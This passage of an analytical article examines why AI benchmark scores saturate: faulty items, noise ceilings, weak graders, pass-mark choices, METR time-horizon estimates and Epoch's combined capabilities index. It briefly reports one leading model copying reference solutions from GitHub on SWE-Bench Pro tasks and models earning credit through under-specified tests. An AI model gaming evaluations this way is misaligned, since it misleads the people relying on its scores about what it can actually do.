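Claude Fable 5's scores of 87% and 88% suggest that Tier 4 was no longer harder for it than the lower tiers, although the Tier 4 score is based on only 41 problems and has a standard error of about five points. Tier 4 was harder for earlier models. With the same adjustment for faulty problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scores about 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 61% on Tier 4.

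The problems that remained after the audit were mostly sound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems (97.6%). Claude Fable 5 had missed five about three months earlier, so GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least four of those. They had been too hard for Claude Fable 5, at least on that run.

Memorisation is another possible explanation for high scores, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI checked this for GPT-5.4 Pro on version 1. On Tiers 1–3, the model scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% on those OpenAI had not. Neither difference was statistically significant.

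### How a faulty item looks in the data

Suppose five models attempt five items. The table lists their results from the weakest model to the strongest, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Item | Results |
|---|---|
| Sound but hard | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| The answer key contains a common mistake | 1 1 0 0 0 |
| The wording allows two readings | 0 1 0 1 0 |
| A necessary figure is missing | 0 0 0 0 0 |
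| Sound but extremely hard | 0 0 0 0 0 |

The item with the mistaken key stands out because weak models beat strong ones on it, so it would get a negative discrimination in the two-parameter formula of item response theory. The ambiguous item would get a discrimination near zero, because success on it has little to do with ability. But the item with the missing figure has the same results as the extremely hard one, so no statistical method that uses only right and wrong answers can distinguish them.

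*FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, checks its problems by measuring how scores on each one correlate with scores on the rest. Six models' scores varied on 177 problems, and the correlation was positive for 73% of these, with a median of 0.36 across all 177. The others are worth rechecking, though with only six models some sound problems will show a negative correlation by chance. The benchmark also has 129 problems that no general-purpose model solved, and the correlation can't be calculated for a problem that every model fails.

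Reading models' answers can reveal more than looking at their scores. If several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong, as it was for a misstated problem that Epoch AI published as an example. But models can also make the same mistake, so a person still has to read the problem.

As models improve, faulty items account for a growing share of their failures. Suppose that 7% of a test's items are faulty and every model fails them. Those items account for 14% of the failures of a model that scores 50%, and 70% of the failures of one that scores 90%. The items that look hardest on a nearly solved benchmark are therefore the most likely to be broken. According to Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them.

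### A ceiling that scores passed

The highest score that a correct solver can expect is the noise ceiling:

Ceiling = 1 − e(1 − c)

Here e is the share of faulty items and c is the chance that a correct solver still gets credit on one of them. If 30% of the items are faulty and a correct solver never gets credit on them, the ceiling is 70%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro are broken. Each of the 731 public tasks asks a model to add a feature or fix a problem in a real software project, and hidden tests then check the result. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by software engineers, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken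 tasks (34.1%). OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, withdrew its recommendation.

Yet the best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have received credit on at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. This is easy on some of the tasks OpenAI counted as broken, because their tests check too little and an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit that counted only unsolvable cases and put them at 15–24%. That would imply a ceiling of 76–85%, which is compatible with the top score.

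Models could also find the answers online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, reports that one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. The model still solved only 237 of those tasks when its access to GitHub was blocked.

A score above the estimated ceiling therefore means that either the estimate is too low or models are getting credit for something other than solving the tasks. SWE-bench Verified also has such a score. OpenAI's sample contained about 82 faulty problems, which would put the ceiling for the 500-problem benchmark near 84%, but Claude Opus 5 later scored 97%.

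Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. By that standard, they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the tasks, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30% because 228 of the repairs mainly fixed the grading setup or the environment. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. To test a repaired instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the instruction alone.

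One task asked for a program that lists installed Mac applications. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test expected "Sample", but the instructions didn't include removing the ".app" ending, so models reported "Sample.app" and all of them failed. After the engineers added the missing requirement, all five systems in the comparison solved the task. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no earlier system had solved, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. An item response model would have assigned these 18 tasks the highest difficulty on the benchmark, though most of them went unsolved because their instructions lacked a few words.

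Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, and at least one system solves every task. Some of the rise may come from repairs that made tasks easier than their writers intended, and some of the 89 discarded tasks could have been hard ones. But most of the instruction repairs only state something the tests already required.

The benchmark did contain a small group of harder tasks. Dan and colleagues selected 51 tasks, about 8% of the total, that at least two of five model families had failed. Claude Opus 5, the best system, solves 50 of them. GPT-6 Astra solves 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30, although those two are tied on the other 591 tasks.

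### When the grader is wrong

A sound question with a correct key can still produce wrong marks if the grader can't recognise a right answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems on which the best models scored around 85%. A mathematician read every problem twice and edited 647 (14.6%). Of the 4,428 problems, 247 are labelled unsuitable for automatic grading because they need an image, ask for a proof or an estimate, or are otherwise defective.

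Some of these questions could never have produced a fair score. GPT-5 correctly replied that 28 problems lacked a figure it needed, but one automatic judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong. On an estimation problem, GPT-5's answer should have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules, but the judge gave it zero.

Ballon and colleagues then compared two judges on the 4,181 suitable problems: Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's creators trained for judging, and GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians checked 100 of these and set aside 14 that involved errors in the problems or answer keys. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different.

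The judges' disagreement grew with difficulty. Omni-Judge scored one of the five tested models 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest quarter. Hard problems often have complicated answers that a model can write in several ways, so a weak judge rejects more correct answers on them. Difficulty estimates based on Omni-Judge's marks would therefore overstate how heavy the tail of hard problems is.

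Formal proofs avoid this fault because a computer can check every step, but the problem statement can still be wrong. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that its translations of the conjectures into the proof-checking language Lean may contain errors.

### Where the pass mark falls

Even when items are sound and grading is accurate, the share of unsolved items depends on the pass mark. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, scores each run as a percentage and counts 85% or more as a pass. By that standard, 32% of all runs pass. Lowering the mark to 75% would raise the share of passing runs to 54%, and raising it to 95% would reduce the share to 7%. The ranking of systems barely changes between marks of 75% and 90%. A forecaster could therefore see far more or far fewer failures without any change in the tasks or the agents.

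A low pass mark can also make a benchmark look finished when models are still improving. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that much apparent saturation arises this way. They rescored published runs from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where any solution can be improved. The contest scores separated the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When they scored each run only as above or below the median human contestant, all ten models were tied, and five passed 39 of the 40 contests.

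Raising the bar moved the problem to other models. If a pass meant matching the contest winner, the newer models fell into two groups, but 89% of the models from before 2026 scored zero on every contest. A single bar can separate only models whose ability is close to it. Dong and colleagues prefer a score that keeps rising above the human reference, up to a limit:

s = min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

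J is the measured quantity, such as a speed or a contest score. The weak baseline, J_base, scores 0, and the human or expert reference, J_ref, scores 1. An invalid solution also scores 0. The limit of 3 prevents one unusual task from dominating the average.

In a small experiment, Dong and colleagues gave four models 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. Three of the models had the same number of passes. Those three passed every run of a task about speeding up a financial calculation, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two models' solutions made it 1.3 times faster. The standard test measures the speed but records only whether it meets a threshold.

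Dong and colleagues report limits to the argument. Extra credit for results above the reference made little difference where few runs reached it, as on METR's software tasks, where only 3.7% did. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks measure a quantity, and the researchers found no such tasks in the samples they checked from three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For tasks that don't measure a quantity, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes comparing different models' correct answers with each other. These comparisons still carried information about ability, but less when the paper's researchers kept only items that more of the strongest models had solved.

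Partial credit below the pass mark could show whether models are getting closer to solving items that none of them pass. On SWE-fficiency, a test of making real software run faster, partial credit below the expert's result separated the models best. On ALE-Bench, the same kind of credit left the top ten models tied, because most of them had already passed the reference. FrontierMath gives no partial credit, so a model that gets nine steps of a problem right and one wrong scores the same as one that can't begin.

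## Is the time a task takes people a good measure of its difficulty for AI?

Item response theory can't estimate the difficulty of an item that no model solves, but evaluators can still time people on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses such times to measure progress. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Across METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI success well on average but much less well for any single task. METR also has few reliable times for the longest tasks, which matter most for studying a benchmark's tail.

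### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's suite had 228 tasks for most of 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time a task takes people. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them instructions and tools similar to the models', and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes at one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

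Each model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with log task length as the difficulty and log horizon as the ability, except that each model, rather than each item, has its own slope. Software finds the h and β that make the results most probable. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

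METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. More recent estimates put the doubling time at three to four months.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours. METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long people would need for similar work in their own jobs. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks.

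### Horizons at higher success rates

Many uses of AI need better than even odds. Solving the curve for t gives the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The 99% horizon is 12 × (1/99)^(1/0.6), or about 20 seconds. A steeper curve with the same 50% horizon gives very different answers:

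| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

The 20-second figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from measurement, and a modest change in slope multiplies it by about 20. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and people's times on very short tasks are hard to measure. Broken tasks would also matter far more, because if one task in a hundred is impossible at every length, even a perfect solver barely reaches 99%.

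METR cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 tries, so a competent engineer's 99% horizon might also look absurdly short.

### Tasks of the same length

METR's formula gives a model the same chance of success on every task of a given length, but actual success rates differ between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only that a task takes people two hours could not tell which group it belonged to.

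Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If task length alone determined a model's chance of success and attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. They actually did so 83% of the time.

This variation hardly affects the 50% horizon but can greatly change the 80% horizon. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving an hour-long task of average difficulty. Suppose a third of hour-long tasks are average, a third are three units easier on the IRT scale and a third are three units harder. The model's chances on the three groups are 80%, 99% and 17%, so it solves a random hour-long task only 65% of the time. If its chance on an average task follows a curve with β = 0.6, tasks have to be about 11 times shorter before it solves 80% of random ones. Its 80% horizon is therefore an hour for tasks of average difficulty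 and between five and six minutes for random ones. At 50%, the model's higher chances on easy tasks offset its lower chances on hard ones, so the two horizons are the same.

### A reanalysis and METR's replies

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, analyzes METR's data with a Bayesian item response theory model in which a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its human time plus random variation specific to that task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length and 0.8 minutes for a task chosen at random. METR had reported about 15 minutes. The post concludes that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and overstate practical ability by roughly a factor of ten.

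Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the points near one hour include unusually hard and easy hour-long tasks. METR also has no estimate of the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, which it would need to calculate a typical horizon. For the latest model in the comparison, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the post's typical horizon was about 110 minutes, METR's horizon was 42 minutes, and the post's random-task horizon was about 5 minutes.

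The post's author conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure a typical horizon, though the claim remains in the summary at the top of the post. The author did not accept that the figure was a random-task horizon either, and suggested that it was "something else entirely". Kwa seems right about what the curve is fitted to, but a logistic curve may not have the right shape for an average over easy and hard tasks.

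Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the random-task horizon is the one to use. But Barry's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's, while the post's were roughly eight times lower. After a quick look at the code, Barry guessed that the post treats measured and estimated task lengths alike. Errors in the estimates would then look like real differences in difficulty, which would widen the spread and shorten the random-task horizon. Barry had heard that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

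Three analyses of largely the same results give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 16, mostly because they treat the spread of difficulty differently. A better estimate would need each person's time on each task they attempted, which the public data don't include.

### Several futures from the same data

To test how well the data determine the trend, the post also fits four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four match past results about equally well. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months. Two of the other shapes allow faster growth, and the fourth levels off. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. Some forecasters connect the 125-year horizon with fully automated coding.

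| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The choice of curve shape moves the forecast date for a 125-year horizon by two and a half years, even excluding the curve that levels off. Using random tasks instead of typical ones matters less, delaying the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months. A tenfold difference in horizon is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months if each doubling takes 4.3 months.

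Kwa pointed out that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected the straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards to fit the full record best. The author then refitted all four shapes to the full record, and they still fitted about equally well, although the older models introduced a kink that no smooth curve matched closely. METR gives a different reason for rejecting a curve that levels off, which is that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. That is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none.

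All of these dates assume that the logarithm of human time measures difficulty the same way from 30 hours, where the suite ends, to 125 years.

### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in task length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and fitting a flexible curve between difficulty and human time. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes therefore needed a much smaller gain in ability than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows the two jumps as equal.

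For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian also used their curves to predict results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Their point estimates were more accurate than those from METR's approach on all 12 measures, with most of the improvement coming from models in the same 2-to-15-minute range.

The overall trend remains after the correction. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes and hours, the points almost coincided with METR's original horizons on a rescaled axis. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of time. Forecasters can use it to judge how fast models have improved on these tasks, but they should be more careful when interpreting a particular number of hours.

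Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship to continue on longer tasks. If difficulty stayed flat from 30 to 300 hours, a small gain in ability would bring all of those tasks within reach almost at once, and the horizon would jump. If difficulty rose steeply, the horizon would stall even as ability kept growing. A forecaster can't tell which to expect from people's times alone, because the slope depends on models' results.

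Human time also predicts AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between the two on questions about videos, and that other researchers found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. There was a similar mismatch between human time and AI success on the *First Proof* problems in research mathematics.

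### When better results lower the horizon

In a March 2026 study, METR examined how much its time horizon estimates depend on choices in the analysis. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure.

The model sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR instead counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved its results. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

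The cause is the shape of the curve. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the formula gives a 2% chance of failing a one-minute task. A curve that fits the altered results, with a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, gives only about a 0.3% chance. A handful of failures on easy tasks is very unlikely under this steeper curve, so the software fits a flatter one, which falls more slowly and reaches 50% at a longer task length. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore raise a model's estimated performance on day-long ones.

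Other reasonable choices also mostly lower the 50% horizon:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Tasks under 15 minutes all count as successes | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Leave out the 34 public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls to 7.2 hours |
| Use a different success curve | recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | recent models fall by 10–15% |
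| Correct for errors in task lengths | frontier models fall by perhaps 30%, with 0–60% possible |

Removing the public tasks lowered the estimate by nearly five hours, almost entirely because of a few long machine-learning problems. Opus 4.6 passed one of these problems on every attempt, while its predecessor had always failed it. METR considers the scores probably legitimate, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks and the model is generally strong on this kind of work.

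Errors in task lengths matter most for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to include many whose lengths were overestimated, so the time horizons of the models that solve them are probably overestimated too.

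### Running out of long tasks

METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction. The suite has few very long tasks, and Barry recalled that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated and gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

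A saturated suite can show that a model is better than its predecessors but not by how much. If a model solves nearly all the long tasks, the data give only a rough minimum for its time horizon, and any more precise estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Unsolved items pose the reverse problem, since the data give only a minimum for their difficulty.

Adding tasks to a benchmark can also change the estimates for models already tested. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. METR (2026) attributes this to the new tasks having a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

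Errors in human times have little effect on the trend in METR's time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised horizons by 28–47%.

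The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all models alike. If every recorded task length were twice the true one, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with difficulty would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them sooner. If it did, the recorded lengths of the hardest tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

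### Longer and less checkable tasks

METR's update of November 20, 2026 added tasks with much longer estimated lengths than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that evaluators find those skills increasingly difficult to measure.

The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier figures, since 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The agreement is loose because the task suites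 differ and the February figure was very uncertain, but the figures don't suggest that difficulty rises steeply just beyond the old suite's limit.

Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

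One likely explanation is that developers train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the result quickly. If so, tasks with easily checked results will tend to be easier for AI than other tasks that take people the same time. For example, a model may routinely solve a two-hour coding problem but be unable to make a two-hour research judgement, even though both have the same length on METR's scale. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that are hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

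### Horizons on real work

Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks employees give them than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

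The 26.7 hours comes from Naam's comparison, which converts scores on an index of many benchmarks into time horizons, and is not a METR measurement. Using the 80% level also exaggerates some differences. Suppose that 15% of the requests in a company's records are impossible, perhaps because they lack necessary information, and that the other 85% follow METR's curve with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. The 80% horizon then falls from 1.2 hours to about 7 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls only from 12 hours to 6.6 hours. If 20% of the requests are impossible, the model doesn't reach 80% at any task length.

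Impossible requests could therefore explain a tenfold gap, but probably not all of what Naam found. METR's own research is consistent with the company data. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

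Naam's evidence about growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A constant share of impossible requests can't explain this, because it would lower every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But four months is a short time, and employees may have started giving the models harder work as the models improved. If the slower growth continues on a fixed set of real tasks, forecasts based on METR's doubling time will be too early for that kind of work.

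## Does combining many benchmarks solve the problem?

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while their scores stay well away from 0% and 100%, and models often pass through that range within a year or two. One remedy is to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. The index is useful for comparing models released years apart, but it provides little information about the last unsolved items on any one benchmark.

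### One curve for each benchmark

The method applies the two-parameter formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

Score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left release dates and computing power out of the fit, so it did not assume the steady rise in ability that they found over time.

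Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and scored 50%, and a new model took only a hard one and scored 73%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0, the old model has an ability of 0 and the third model an ability of 2. Because the third model scored 27% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above the model's ability, at 3. The new model scored 73% on the same benchmark, so its ability is 4, four units above the old model's. If the hard benchmark's slope is also unknown, at least two models have to take both benchmarks.

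According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

### What a shallow slope reveals

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

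Epoch AI interprets the slope, α, as a sign of how widely a benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. If models always solved problems below their ability and always failed problems above it, the slope would give the spread exactly. Difficulty would then follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81/α, which is about 9 index points for ARC-AGI and 23 for WeirdML.

Real models are less consistent, which also makes the slope shallower, so these figures are better read as upper limits. Partial credit has a similar effect, and WeirdML gives it because it measures how accurate a model's programs are. A shallow slope is a reason to suspect that items vary widely in difficulty, but confirming this requires the results for each item.

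### From an index value to a score

Epoch AI publishes the index values and scores behind its curves for several benchmarks. One is the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the American school contest, and another is FrontierMath. A rough fit to the 2025 data gives the Mock AIME a difficulty of about 138 and a slope of 0.25, and FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 a difficulty of about 156 and a slope of 0.16. For a model with an index value of 145, the expected scores are:

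Mock AIME: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25 × 7)) = 85%

FrontierMath: 1 / (1 + exp(0.16 × 11)) = 15%

Grok 4, with an index score of 145.9, actually scored 84% on the easier test and 12% on the harder one. Ten more index points would raise the expected scores to 99% and 46%, so the same gain in ability adds about 13 percentage points to the expected score on the easier test and 31 on the harder one.

### The forecasts

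Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. (These are the paper's own units, in which GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65.) Extending the line gives about 4.4 by October 2028. They also related ability to METR's time horizon:

Horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This relation explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon and implies a doubling time of about four months. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Judging by the formula, these seem to be 168-hour weeks, so the central forecast would equal about 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

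The forecast of ability has been close so far. Its rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on the index's scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so that rate gives 161 by June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That model's index value is 162.5.

Forecasts of this kind are more vulnerable to a change in the trend. Ho and colleagues tested a forecast that used only data from before September 2024, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the earlier kind. The starting date of the data matters too. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse results from before 2023, their estimated rate fell to 0.42 units a year and their forecast for 2028 fell to about 3.8. Dropping benchmarks at random made less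 difference and gave a median rate of 0.54.

### Detecting an acceleration

A sudden acceleration could be a sign that AI systems are speeding up AI research, so Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method would detect one. A typical simulation covers 2020 to 2030, with 600 models and 30 benchmarks. Model ability and benchmark difficulty rise linearly until the start of 2027, when ability begins to rise faster. The researchers score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discard scores close to 0% or 100%. They estimate abilities from the remaining scores, fit a line with one bend to the record-setting models, and count an acceleration if the slope increases enough at the bend.

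With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. But the method raised an alarm in 38% of simulations without acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If a forecaster thought there was a one in ten chance that progress had just doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a doubling.

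On real data, the method detected an acceleration in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2. METR's time horizons also seemed to speed up in 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely. The two measures are not fully independent, though, because they cover many of the same models.

### One-sided tails

The formula uses a symmetric S-curve, in which the climb from 80% to 99% mirrors the climb from 1% to 20%. It therefore can't represent a benchmark with a long tail of very hard items but no matching tail of very easy ones.

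Suppose 80% of a benchmark's items have a difficulty of 140 on the index and the other 20% have a difficulty of 180, all with a discrimination of 0.25. A symmetric curve that matches the benchmark scores at 20% and 50% predicts a score of 90% at an index value of about 152, but the actual score doesn't reach 90% until 180. At 14 index points a year, the prediction is two years too early.

The data are too coarse to determine the curve's shape near the top. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which amounts to assuming that benchmarks have no tails, and it fitted about as well as the S-curve. Both had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the whole unsolved part of the benchmark for a model that scores 90%.

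Still, combining benchmarks can help a forecaster distinguish a tail of hard problems in one benchmark from a slowdown in progress, because the combined index is based mostly on other tests. If the index keeps rising while one benchmark's scores fall below its curve, the cause is probably something about that benchmark. For example, GPT-5 scored 87% and 91% on the Mock AIME at two settings, where the rough curve predicts about 95%. The gap could be due to a small tail of hard problems or to chance.

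### Faulty items and the top of the scale

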